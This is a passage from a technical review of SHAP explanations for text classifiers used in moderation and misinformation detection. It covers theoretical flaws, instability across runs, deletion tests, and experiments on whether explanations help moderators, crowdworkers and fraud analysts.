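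Relevance also has a weakness when features constrain each other. The guarantee must hold for every combination of feature values, including those no post can have, and those combinations alone can make a feature relevant.

Later work by the same group keeps Shapley's formula and changes what goes into it. According to *The Explanation Game* (2025), the flaws come solely from the value function. The simplest replacement gives a coalition 1 if its values guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't, much as a group of voters either has a majority or lacks one. For the post with pronouns, a hashtag and no negative sentiment, the two versions give:

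| Feature | SHAP value | Value with the new function |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sentiment | −0.375 | 0.50 |
| Hashtag | 0.125 | 0 |

The irrelevant hashtag now gets a value of zero. For the version of the post with negative sentiment, the new values are 1/6 for pronouns, 2/3 for sentiment and 1/6 for the hashtag, so every relevant feature gets a positive value. But the new values are never negative and always add up to 1, so they don't show which way a feature pushed the output or how far the prediction is from the average.

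Checking whether a feature is relevant is tractable for a single decision tree, but Huang and Marques-Silva note that it is NP-complete for a broader class of logical circuits, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) outlines a simple modification of the SHAP software that fixes some of the problems. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which comes from outside the group and is mainly about databases, accepts that the critique casts doubt on SHAP's guarantees and proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible replacements.

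### When explanation methods disagree

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that Krishna and co-authors named this the "disagreement problem" and measured how much the methods differ.

Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Suppose a model computes x²y, and we explain the input x = y = 1 from a baseline of zero. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so SHAP gives each of them 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives x 2/3 and y 1/3, because the output responds twice as strongly to x along the path. Both divisions add up to 1, and each is correct by its method's own definition.

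In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared these two methods on harmful comments. They trained RoBERTa, a transformer, on 20,000 comments from news websites and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 0.94, though calling every comment harmless would have scored 0.92. The model found 196 of the 316 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 harmless ones.

SHAP tended to concentrate credit on a few explicit words. For correctly flagged comments, these were typically insults, which made the explanations easy to follow. In some false alarms, it highlighted a single negative word or a political term. Integrated Gradients spread credit over more of the text. For one harmless comment, its highest-ranked tokens included "away", "war", "to" and "http", from which a moderator would learn very little.

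Dhara and Sheth suggest that Integrated Gradients captures more context but gives less clear explanations. Their evidence is thin, because they inspected selected examples and didn't measure how well either method matched the model. A spread-out explanation could reflect real use of context or just noise. The two methods may also have represented missing words differently, which could explain some of the difference.

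Comparing SHAP values with readable model weights should be more decisive. Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022), in *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, trained a logistic regression to separate reliable from unreliable news using 30,000 words and short phrases. They ranked these features by weight and by mean absolute SHAP value. The overlap between the two lists peaked at 59% for the top 17 and settled at 35% to 40% for lists of more than 46 features.

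SHAP's list of the top 50 words left out most of the news outlet names in the top 50 by weight, including "cnn" and "breitbart". It instead included many common words, such as "the", which ranked 6,557th by weight. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may not be suitable for text.

But the two rankings measure different things. In a linear model, a word's mean absolute SHAP value depends on both its weight and how much its use varies between articles. So an outlet's name that appears in few articles can rank low by SHAP value despite a large weight, like the rare hashtag in the earlier example.

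They also mistakenly thought that one word could not be the top contributor to "reliable" in some articles and to "unreliable" in others. A word's SHAP value changes sign depending on whether an article uses the word more or less than average.

The finding is still a warning to validators, because the average SHAP ranking hid much of a shortcut they would want to find, the use of outlets' names. Every article from a given outlet had the same label, so a model could do well by recognising the outlet. Testing on articles from outlets absent from the training data exposed the shortcut. The logistic regression's accuracy fell from 84% to 74%, and a transformer's fell from 91% to 75%.

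### How stable the values are

The discussion so far has assumed exact SHAP values, but repeated runs of one method can disagree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* drew five sets of 100 background rows and explained the same predictions with each. For a neural network trained on part of a dataset of 45,000 credit records, the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. On two small datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

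The SHAP values changed little between runs. By the study's measure of overall distance between two explanations, almost no pair of runs differed enough to matter. The ranking of features changed because several had similar values, so small errors were enough to swap them. High confidence in a prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation.

On the small datasets, retraining the model with another random seed generally changed the explanations more than using new background data did, while on the large datasets new background data generally changed them more. This makes sense because a model has more freedom to differ between training runs when it has fewer examples to fit.

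Repeatability is poor evidence that an explanation is right. Summarising the background data into a few representative rows, a common way to save time, made the results much more repeatable but also changed them. For a decision tree trained on the credit data, the top three features differed noticeably from those obtained with the full background data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for a random sample of rows.

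The study used KernelSHAP and a similar sampling method, even for tree-based models. TreeSHAP would remove the errors from sampling coalitions, but the attributions would still depend on the background data and the training run.

Small errors can change a ranking even in simple models. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP library's rankings with exact ones for 3,200 inputs to models with six to ten yes-or-no features. The library's order was entirely correct for 3.5% of the inputs.

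### Deletion and ablation tests

Researchers often test faithfulness by deletion. They hide the features with the highest attributions, usually by replacing them with average or random values, and measure how far the prediction falls. If it falls faster than when they hide features in another order, they consider the attributions faithful.

The earlier forest shows the weakness of this test. In that forest, 70 trees split on the pronoun count and 30 on the word count. It gave long posts with many pronouns a score of 0.9 and the equally common short posts with few pronouns a score of 0.1. For a long post, marginal SHAP attributed 0.28 to the pronoun count and 0.12 to the word count.

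Suppose we hide the pronoun count by replacing it with the count from a random background post. Half the time nothing changes. The other half, 70 trees switch to 0.1 and the output is 0.34. The average output is 0.62, a fall of 0.28. Hiding the word count in the same way gives a fall of 0.12. These falls match the SHAP values exactly because both are computed by running the forest on the same impossible posts. A high score on this test would therefore not show that the explanation describes how the forest treats real posts.

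Replacing the hidden feature with values from similar posts avoids this, but then hiding either post length or pronoun count has no effect, because all the other long posts also have many pronouns. This version of the test would favour conditional SHAP. Anyone who designs a deletion test has to decide what an absent feature means, and that is the decision the test was supposed to check.

In an ablation test, researchers retrain the model without the feature, as in the vaccine study. This avoids running the model on impossible posts, but the new model can use word counts instead of pronoun counts and be just as accurate. The test therefore can't show that 70 of the original trees relied on pronouns.

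Deletion tests on text have a similar problem, because a transformer's output may also change due to the gaps that the missing words leave. Even a good score on any of these tests would not show whether the explanation helps the person reading it.

### Checks for a feature-based classifier

A validator with access to the classifier can start by changing inputs directly. For a negative post with four pronouns, the tree trained on 100 posts gives 0.9, and pronouns have a marginal SHAP value of 0.14. Lowering the count to two drops the output to 0.5, so a platform that acts on posts above 0.6 would no longer act on this one. Trying every pronoun count from 0 to 10 takes 11 predictions per post. Editing the post and recomputing all its features is better still, because one edit can change several of them.

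The validator can plot the results from the edited posts on the same chart as the SHAP values. If the SHAP values for pronouns rise with the pronoun count but the results from the edited posts do not, the explanation depends on interactions or unrealistic inputs, and the validator should rely on the edits.

Feature rankings need a measure of uncertainty. The validator can draw five sets of background posts, retrain the classifier five times, and report how often each feature stays in the top three. Adding a column of random numbers before retraining provides a baseline. A real feature that ranks no higher than the random column may be unimportant, or it may share credit with near-copies. Removing the feature and its near-copies together helps distinguish these cases.

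To find rare shortcuts, the validator should look at the posts with the largest SHAP values for each feature, not just the averages. Testing the classifier on authors, forums or outlets that were not in the training data can reveal shortcuts that no chart shows.

A model's developer can deliberately produce misleading attributions, so an outside validator should ask for access to the classifier itself and not accept SHAP charts as a substitute.

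## Whether explanations help people judge posts

A SHAP value can describe a classifier correctly and still not help a moderator who spends 18 seconds on each post. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing judgements made with and without them, either by different people or by the same people at different times. They have run such experiments with professional moderators, journalists and crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online).

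The experiments below showed participants highlighted words, edited versions of the post, or short written reasons, not SHAP values of hand-designed features. In several, people made the explanations by hand, because the researchers wanted to test good explanations rather than the limits of current software. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about SHAP.

### Speed

For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced Snapchat moderators to judge 2,400 text posts each. They saw 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post allegedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the rest as a dehumanising comparison. The rule text would only describe dehumanising speech in general.

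The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which would come to about 35 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Judging by the reported standard error, the true saving is probably between 0.7 and 2 seconds per post. The rule text made no measurable difference. The tags probably saved time by showing moderators which words to look at. They also implied that the post broke the rules, but that can't explain the saving, because the rule text implied it too. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, while 80% said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt.

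The effect of the tags varied widely between moderators. Nine became clearly faster, 13 did not clearly change and three became slower. All three who slowed down had worked with the tags first, and they may still have been adjusting to the posts, which 12 of the 25 moderators said were unlike those they usually review. Among the 16 who used the tags later, seven sped up and none slowed down. The researchers rotated the order of the three settings, so this adjustment is unlikely to explain the average speed-up.

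Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but it was not a sensitive measure, because 90% of the posts broke the policy and a moderator who flagged everything would have scored 90%. The researchers also found no significant change on the other 10%, where the tags wrongly suggested a violation, so these moderators apparently did not defer to wrong tags. The researchers also put faulty tags on a tenth of the posts that did break the rules, but those tags still pointed to the right decision, so they could not show whether moderators relied on tags too much.

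Human annotators had made the correct tags. Calabrese and colleagues chose not to use a model because the best published one had an F1 score of only 53%. That model dates from 2022, and newer ones would probably do better, but the 7.4% is still an estimate for mostly correct tags.

A SHAP display for a transformer could highlight the same phrases, though it would not label one as the target and another as the insult. A chart of hand-designed features would not highlight phrases at all. If it shows 0.14 for the pronoun count, the moderator still has to find the pronouns, and a sentiment score may come from words scattered across the post. In this respect the chart resembles the rule text, which saved no time. Unlike the rule text, though, the chart describes the individual post, so it might do better.

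Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* that explanations slowed people down. They asked 283 crowdworkers to judge 12 tweets that a transformer had classified as hateful towards Asian people. One group saw only the tweet and the classification. A second also saw a saliency map from LIME, which, like KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs for altered versions of the text. A third saw a counterfactual, a slightly edited tweet that would no longer be classified as hateful. The researchers wrote the counterfactuals by hand because software-generated ones often made no sense or differed too much from the original tweet.

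People in both explanation groups spent longer on the task than those without explanations. This could be consistent with the result for moderators if explanations slow people down at first and save time only after some practice. Calabrese and colleagues discarded the first 20 posts in each setting to give moderators time to get used to the display, while the crowdworkers' whole task was 12 tweets.

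### Accuracy

The largest gains in accuracy come from Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*. In their first study, 213 crowdworkers judged whether eight claims about Covid-19 were true. GPT-4o generated two kinds of explanation. One discussed the claim's wording, including its grammar, tone and structure, which is close to what hand-designed features measure. The other discussed the speaker's job, party and record of accuracy, and the setting in which the claim appeared. Each participant belonged to one of five groups:

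| Explanation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.7% |
| Wording | 73.1% |
| Speaker and setting | 70.6% |
| Both, pointing to the same answer | 85.1% |
| Both, pointing to different answers | 60.6% |

The researchers left out GPT-4o's overall verdict to isolate the effect of the explanations. But each explanation argued that the claim was either true or false, and participants had to identify which in order to pass a screening question. Some of the gain may come from following that answer rather than understanding the reasons. The last row is consistent with this. People in that group read as many reasons as the group in the row above, but the reasons did not support a single answer, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who read nothing. A sixth group that saw only "true" or "false" would have shown how much the reasons contributed.

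The gains also depend on how often the explanations were right. In the pool of claims the researchers drew from, when GPT-4o's two explanations agreed, their verdict was correct only 44% of the time. Always following such explanations would give the same score, but participants scored 85%. The researchers selected a small set of claims and reviewed the explanations, so the ones participants saw were probably much better than those in the rest of the pool. If so, the results show how well people do with good explanations, and may not hold if a platform attached GPT-4o's explanations to every claim.

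In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) asked 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists to rate the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with the rating of a simulated AI system that was right about six of them. One group saw only the AI's rating. A second also saw highlighted claims and emotional language, and a label describing readability as "easy", "medium" or "hard". A third saw the rating and a short written explanation. Humans had prepared both the highlights and the written explanations.

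With the AI's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 0.73 to 0.82, while the journalists' barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.89. These figures combine the three groups, so they mainly reflect the effect of getting a rating. Schmitt and colleagues also conclude that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level, because the gap between the two was statistically significant with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with written explanations (p = 0.32).

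That reasoning has a gap, because the difference was not significant with the rating alone either (p = 0.06). At most ten journalists used any one version, so the study could have missed even a sizeable difference. A better test would compare crowdworkers who saw written explanations with those who saw only the rating, but the researchers report no such test.

A second paper on the same experiment, *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), concludes more cautiously that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but did not consistently improve performance. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but the results also varied more from person to person. An average could hide that an explanation helps some readers and misleads others.

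Even a clear benefit from these written explanations would not carry over to SHAP, because they drew on fact-checkers' reports and could include facts missing from the article. A reader who learns that a quoted statistic is wrong has new evidence about the article. A SHAP value shows only how the classifier used information it already had, so it cannot help a reader check the statistic if the classifier had no information about its accuracy.

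The researchers also asked participants how they usually decide whether an article is reliable. About 69% of the answers mentioned the reputation or credibility of the source, and 16% mentioned checking facts. Language use was among the less common answers. A SHAP chart for a classifier that uses only sentiment, pronouns and hashtags would leave out what most of these people look for.

Schmitt and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2021 experiment by Mohseni and co-authors, in which people reviewed news with an AI assistant. Explanations helped them understand the assistant and adjust their trust to its limitations, but did not improve their performance on the task.

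Nguyen and colleagues also report no gain in accuracy over showing the tweet alone. They report higher accuracy with saliency maps than with counterfactuals, but the paper's two averages are too close together to produce the effect size it gives. At most, the result suggests that saliency maps were better than counterfactuals, without showing by how much.

### When the classifier is wrong

Whether an explanation improves accuracy depends partly on how often the classifier is right. Suppose a moderator makes a yes-or-no decision after seeing the classifier's answer. If p is the share of posts the classifier gets right, a the share of right answers the moderator accepts, and b the share of wrong answers the moderator accepts, then

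moderator's accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

The share b measures overreliance. Suppose that without explanations a moderator accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A merely persuasive explanation might raise both figures by ten points, while one that exposes mistakes might lower the acceptance of wrong answers to 30% and leave the other figure alone. The moderator's accuracy would then be:

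| Classifier is right on | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of posts | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 50% of posts | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| 40% of posts | 66% | 64% | 78% |

In the first row, the persuasive explanation does best, although it increases overreliance. An experiment with a mostly accurate classifier can therefore show a benefit from explanations that only make people more likely to agree with it. Schmitt and colleagues' AI was right on 75% of items, so higher accuracy among participants would not by itself show that they had become better at spotting its errors.

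Moderators may work under conditions closer to the lower rows. According to Calabrese and colleagues, platforms usually remove posts automatically when the system is highly confident and send the others to people. Human reviewers therefore see the posts on which the classifier is least reliable. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, 77% of all the test tweets that the classifier called hateful were hateful, but only six of the 12 low-confidence ones shown to participants were. A platform testing explanations should use the posts its moderators receive, because a persuasive explanation that helps on a random sample could do nothing or cause harm on those posts.

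Schmitt and colleagues included two items that the AI rated wrongly, a true one rated as fake and a fake one rated as true. On these items, both crowdworkers and journalists became less accurate after seeing the AI's rating. But both groups moved towards the rating less than on the other items, and the journalists resisted it more than the crowdworkers.

The researchers conclude that explanations can lead crowdworkers to trust wrong predictions. But they compared crowdworkers' answers before and after the rating without separating those who saw explanations from those who did not. The result shows that a wrong rating misled crowdworkers, but not whether explanations made this worse. They might have, because crowdworkers who saw either kind of explanation reported more trust in the system than those who saw only the rating.

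A 2023 experiment by Wang and co-authors gives more direct evidence that wrong explanations can mislead people. Calabrese and colleagues report that wrong explanations in the experiment could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post contained hate speech. Calabrese and colleagues add that crowdworkers often change such judgements over time even without new information, so some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the explanations.

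Gong and colleagues' second study shows how badly people can do with conflicting reasons. This time, 231 crowdworkers judged claims about Covid-19 or politics. Those in the explanation groups read one explanation, gave an answer, read the other explanation and answered again:

| Explanations | Covid-19 claims | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 56.5% |
| Wording first, then agreement | 73.7% | 70.2% |
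| Speaker first, then agreement | 68.8% | 77.8% |
| Wording first, then conflict | 31.6% | 29.3% |
| Speaker first, then conflict | 35.4% | 22.2% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the conflicting pairs seem to have steered people towards wrong answers. But the researchers did not test whether these groups did worse than the group without explanations, and the first study found no such drop when people saw both explanations together. The researchers also chose only 24 claims, divided between two topics and between agreeing and conflicting explanations, so each figure probably rests on about six claims. A few unusually misleading explanations could have produced the drop, and recruiting more participants would not have corrected for that.

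The features in a SHAP chart usually conflict, with some raising the output and others lowering it. Unlike GPT-4o's paragraphs, SHAP values have sizes and a total, so a reader can see which side outweighs the other. But the sizes wouldn't help someone who ignores them and picks the feature that supports a first impression. One of Gong and colleagues' participants did something similar with the written explanations. The participant initially believed a claim was true, and said this belief grew stronger because part of the explanation supported it.

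Letting people interact with the classifier may help them more than adding reasons for its output. Schmitt and colleagues also describe a 2018 fact-checking experiment by An Nguyen and co-authors. Correct predictions improved people's performance and wrong ones often reduced it, but people given wrong predictions did better when they could interact with those predictions. For a classifier of posts, this could mean letting the moderator remove a phrase and see how the output changes, much as a validator would. The moderator would also not have to interpret a SHAP value.

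### Trust and preference

An explanation can also reduce trust. For *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*, Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) showed 344 crowdworkers a mock online discussion about vaccines in which an AI system had flagged two of six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the flags. The second could open an explanation that described the suspicious characteristics of the comment and the passages in which they appeared. The third also saw how confident the system was. The median ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

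| | Flag only | Explanation | Explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5.17 | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Understandability | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Usability | 5.40 | 5.60 | 5.40 |
| Agreement with the flags | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The fall in agreement is statistically clear for both explanation groups. The fall in trust is less certain. The researchers call the difference between the first two groups significant, but their table gives an adjusted p-value of 0.14. That figure is probably a mistake, because the test statistic of 2.71 corresponds to an adjusted value of about 0.02, and 0.14 is the correct value for the next comparison in the table. But when the researchers accounted for age, gender and other characteristics, the drop in trust shrank to about a quarter of a point and narrowly missed significance.

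Bezzaoui and colleagues did not measure whether people judged the comments correctly, so the lower agreement could be good or bad. If the flags were right, the explanations made people's judgements worse. The researchers suggest that detailed explanations may have prompted people to examine the classifications more critically. That would be useful in a moderator, whose job is partly to catch the classifier's mistakes.

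By contrast, Schmitt and colleagues found higher trust, perhaps because their written explanations presented evidence about whether an article was true. The explanations in the vaccine discussion described signs of disinformation in a comment, which is closer to what a SHAP chart does. A reader who learns that a system flagged a comment partly for its emotional language may reasonably trust the flag less. If this is why trust fell, an accurate SHAP explanation of a weak classifier should lower trust too, and a platform shouldn't count that as a failure.

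People often like explanations that help them little. Before the main experiment, Bezzaoui and colleagues showed designs to eight people, who all preferred the longer explanations and found it helpful to see the passages behind a classification. In the experiment, explanations that followed these preferences did not make the system easier to understand. Among the Snapchat moderators, 84% preferred the tags, but only 36% became clearly faster with them. Participants in Gong and colleagues' first study rated conflicting explanations as more useful than a single explanation (4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.39 for wording and 4.55 for the speaker), although they were less accurate with them.

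Explanations can satisfy people's desire to know how a system reached its rating without improving their decisions. Schmitt and colleagues report in their second paper that, in the experiment on news items, 20.3% of the people who saw only the AI's rating asked for more detail about how the system reached it, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with written explanations.

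Ratings of clarity and usefulness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring decisions, but researchers have often relied on them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a 2021 dashboard by Bunde that used feature importance to explain why a post was predicted to be harmful. Of the earlier designs they describe, it is the most similar to a SHAP chart for moderators, and they list it among studies that evaluated how people perceived the explanations.

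Readers can also misunderstand numbers. One of the eight people who reviewed Bezzaoui and colleagues' designs objected to confidence scores because no post would ever be "100% compliant". The reviewer had read the percentage as a grade for the post instead of a measure of the system's certainty, even though the researchers had explained it. SHAP values are harder to interpret than percentages because the reader also needs to know the base value and whether the units are probabilities or log-odds.

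A platform that wants to test SHAP charts could randomly assign moderators to see the post alone, the post with the classifier's verdict, or the post with the verdict and the chart. Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of the chart. Schmitt and colleagues note that, according to some researchers, an explanation can increase trust whatever its content. A fourth group could therefore see charts with the SHAP values shuffled among the features. If moderators did equally well with real and shuffled charts, the attributions would not be helping.

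### Discomfort

Moderators spend their days reading material that can harm them, so an explanation that reduced their distress could be worth having even if it improved neither speed nor accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to rate six unpleasant feelings, such as sadness and fear, from 1 to 5 before and after the task. The total rose by an average of 3.4 points for people without explanations and 1.7 for those with saliency maps.

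This result needs to be replicated. The experiment compared three groups on five measures, which allows 15 pairwise comparisons, and the p-value for this one was 0.033. Even if explanations had no effect, about one of the 15 would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. The participants also read only 12 tweets, while a moderator may read hundreds of posts a day.

The researchers suggest that saliency maps let people look at the few most hateful words without taking in the whole sentence. If that is the reason for the relief, people could also judge posts less accurately, because a post that quotes an insult to condemn it contains the same words as one that uses the insult sincerely. The Snapchat moderators stressed that even with tags, they still had to read the post for context.

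Counterfactuals did not have the same benefit. Among people who saw them, discomfort rose by 4.1 points for Asian participants and by 1.7 for the others. Agreement with negative statements about China and South Korea also rose slightly more among people who saw counterfactuals than among those who saw no explanations.

One of the counterfactuals suggests a reason. The original tweet insulted Chinese people and ended with a hashtag that blamed China for the virus. Removing only the hashtag made the classifier label the tweet non-hateful, although the insult remained. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such examples may have led people to see the remaining text as acceptable. The counterfactual was faithful to the classifier and would have helped a validator find a serious weakness, but it pointed people judging whether the tweet was hateful to the wrong part of the text.

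## Whether SHAP charts help analysts and people who check models

None of the experiments on posts tested a bar chart of SHAP values with one bar per feature, such as sentiment or pronouns. Researchers have tested these charts on other tasks, like spotting fraudulent purchases, where the model's inputs are a table of named features.

In fraud review, as in moderation, people review the cases a model is uncertain about. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studies an online retailer that uses a random forest to score each purchase for risk. The retailer automatically approves the 82% of purchases with the lowest scores and rejects the 3% with the highest, and analysts review the rest.

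The comparison is also weaker because fraud analysts see much the same information that the model uses, such as addresses and card history. Moderators read the post itself, and the model's features leave out most of its meaning. Reading the post could make a chart more useful, because the moderator can notice that the model has mistaken a joke for an insult, or it could settle the question and make the chart redundant. An analyst knows what a new billing address suggests, but few moderators would know how to interpret a type-token ratio of 0.87. Analysts also spend around a minute on a purchase, compared with 18 seconds per post for the Snapchat moderators, so reading a chart would take up a larger share of a moderator's time.

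### Eight versions of SHAP

The largest of these studies, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, compared eight versions of SHAP. Thirty-seven people reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on pregnancy risk, loans, income and card fraud. For each case, they saw the model's risk score, either alone or with a chart from one of the eight versions, without knowing which version. The chart showed the four features with the largest SHAP values and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

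The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Those for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation:

| Source of values for absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Any value in the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
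| Background cases (marginal SHAP) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background cases, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Similar cases (conditional SHAP) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered cases with a different outcome | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Background cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight explanation versions reliably changed accuracy, but three clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If people were strongly confident in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%. These three effects are too large to be plausibly due to chance, even with eight versions tested. But the paper's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong, because the effect of marginal SHAP was well within the margin of error.

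The accuracy results don't rule out real effects. Judging by the standard errors, the 95% interval for marginal SHAP runs from about 0.53 to 1.09. If people got 75% of cases right without an explanation, they would get between 61% and 77% right with one. This makes a large gain unlikely, but not a large loss. For the version that draws each feature separately, the same calculation gives 71% to 84%, so a useful gain is possible.

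Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that higher confidence without higher accuracy risks automation bias, where people defer too readily to a machine. Their main results don't show whether this happened, because a person can feel surer of a decision they would have made anyway. Measuring overreliance would require comparing how often people accepted wrong scores with and without a chart. The researchers have released the individual reviews, so someone could make this comparison.

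Only five of the participants were professional fraud analysts. They were no more accurate than the others, so this may matter less than it seems, but five people are too few to show how professionals respond to SHAP.

The study also tested whether standard measures of explanation quality predict what people think of an explanation. None was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Filling in zeros scored best on the deletion test but worst on clarity. Researchers often assume that explanations are easier to read when they concentrate credit on a few features, but the version that did this most was among the three that people found confusing. However, every chart showed only four bars, so participants could not see how the remaining credit was spread.

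People gave the highest clarity ratings to the version of SHAP that samples each absent feature separately. This version ignores correlations between features, so it produces impossible inputs even more often than marginal SHAP does. A platform that chose a value function by asking moderators which charts were clearest could therefore choose the one that tests the classifier on the least realistic posts.

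### Fraud analysts with and without SHAP

Two earlier experiments used the same three professional fraud analysts. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed 1,300 purchases, half of them fraudulent. They saw the purchase alone, with the model's score, or with the score and an explanation of it. The SHAP explanation listed the six features with the largest values, coloured red or green by direction.

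Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue, and analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. They mainly measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, because missing an expensive fraud costs the retailer more than briefly blocking a cheap sale. They also added a condition in which the explanation listed randomly chosen features.

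| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, repeat | Revenue lost, repeat | Time, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Purchase and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Purchase, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Purchase, score and random features | | | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |

In the first experiment, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with SHAP than with the score alone. The two conditions had only 300 and 200 purchases, so the margin of error is about nine points. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. Even with SHAP, the analysts did no better than with no model.

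In the repeat, SHAP improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and the analysts took 16 seconds longer per purchase. About six of those seconds come from the ten minutes the researchers assumed for each purchase passed to a senior colleague, because the analysts passed on about five more out of 500 with SHAP. The other ten seconds are a real delay, but practice might have shortened it, since SHAP was the first explanation the analysts used.

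Accuracy is a poor measure in the repeat study because approving every purchase would have been 85% accurate. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could easily be chance, but it is still a reason to measure missed frauds, or missed abuse, separately from accuracy.

The random-features condition resembles the shuffled-chart test suggested earlier for moderators. The analysts rated the available information as high quality for 64% of purchases with SHAP, 54% with the score alone, and far fewer with random features. Yet they decided about equally well in all three conditions. This suggests that the content of the SHAP explanations did not help them. However, they saw the random features near the end of the experiment, when they may have learned to ignore explanations.

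In interviews, the analysts suggested using explanations to change how the screen displayed the purchase, so they could find the relevant details without scanning everything. The Snapchat moderators had a similar aid, tagged phrases, which saved them time. For a classifier of posts, the screen might underline the pronouns in a post when the pronoun count has a large SHAP value.

Lundberg and co-authors found that five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery when they had a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the study didn't test the prediction alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the prediction.

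### Checking alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people recognise false alarms. In the first experiment, 102 students judged, for each of ten people, whether a random forest had correctly predicted an income above $50,000 a year. They saw each case first with the model's confidence score and then with a SHAP chart.

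Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test ruled out a difference of five points or more in either direction, which is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than a non-significant result alone. But the result covers only ten cases and a model with five features, and the researchers had expected SHAP to save effort mainly when there were many features. The students may also have been reluctant to change an answer they had already given. A second experiment avoided this by showing each case once, and Weerts and colleagues again report no significant benefit. The two experiments had 159 participants in total.

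The students' written reflections show that when an explanation matched their intuition, they took it as evidence that the prediction was right. When it didn't, they adjusted the model's confidence score. One group thought a probability was too low because a capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense to them.

SHAP charts are supposed to help people spot a classifier's mistakes, but this depends on readers interpreting the bars correctly. In the earlier example with pronouns and stop words, the sign of a SHAP value depended on the value function. A moderator who distrusts a prediction because a bar points the wrong way may therefore be reacting to the choice of value function rather than an error by the classifier.

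### When a chart changes someone's mind

An explanation could help people most when they disagree with a model. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people, who saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: highlighted data, a bar chart or a text. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

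Among people without experience of AI, those who saw bar charts had 4.9 times the odds of switching to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with those who saw no explanation. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 20.7. The two groups also used different systems. People without explanations took part in a first round, in which the researchers had fixed the AI's suggestions in advance, while those who saw bar charts took part in a second round with a trained model and SHAP values. The systems were equally accurate but may have made mistakes about different students, which could affect the comparison because some mistakes are more convincing than others.

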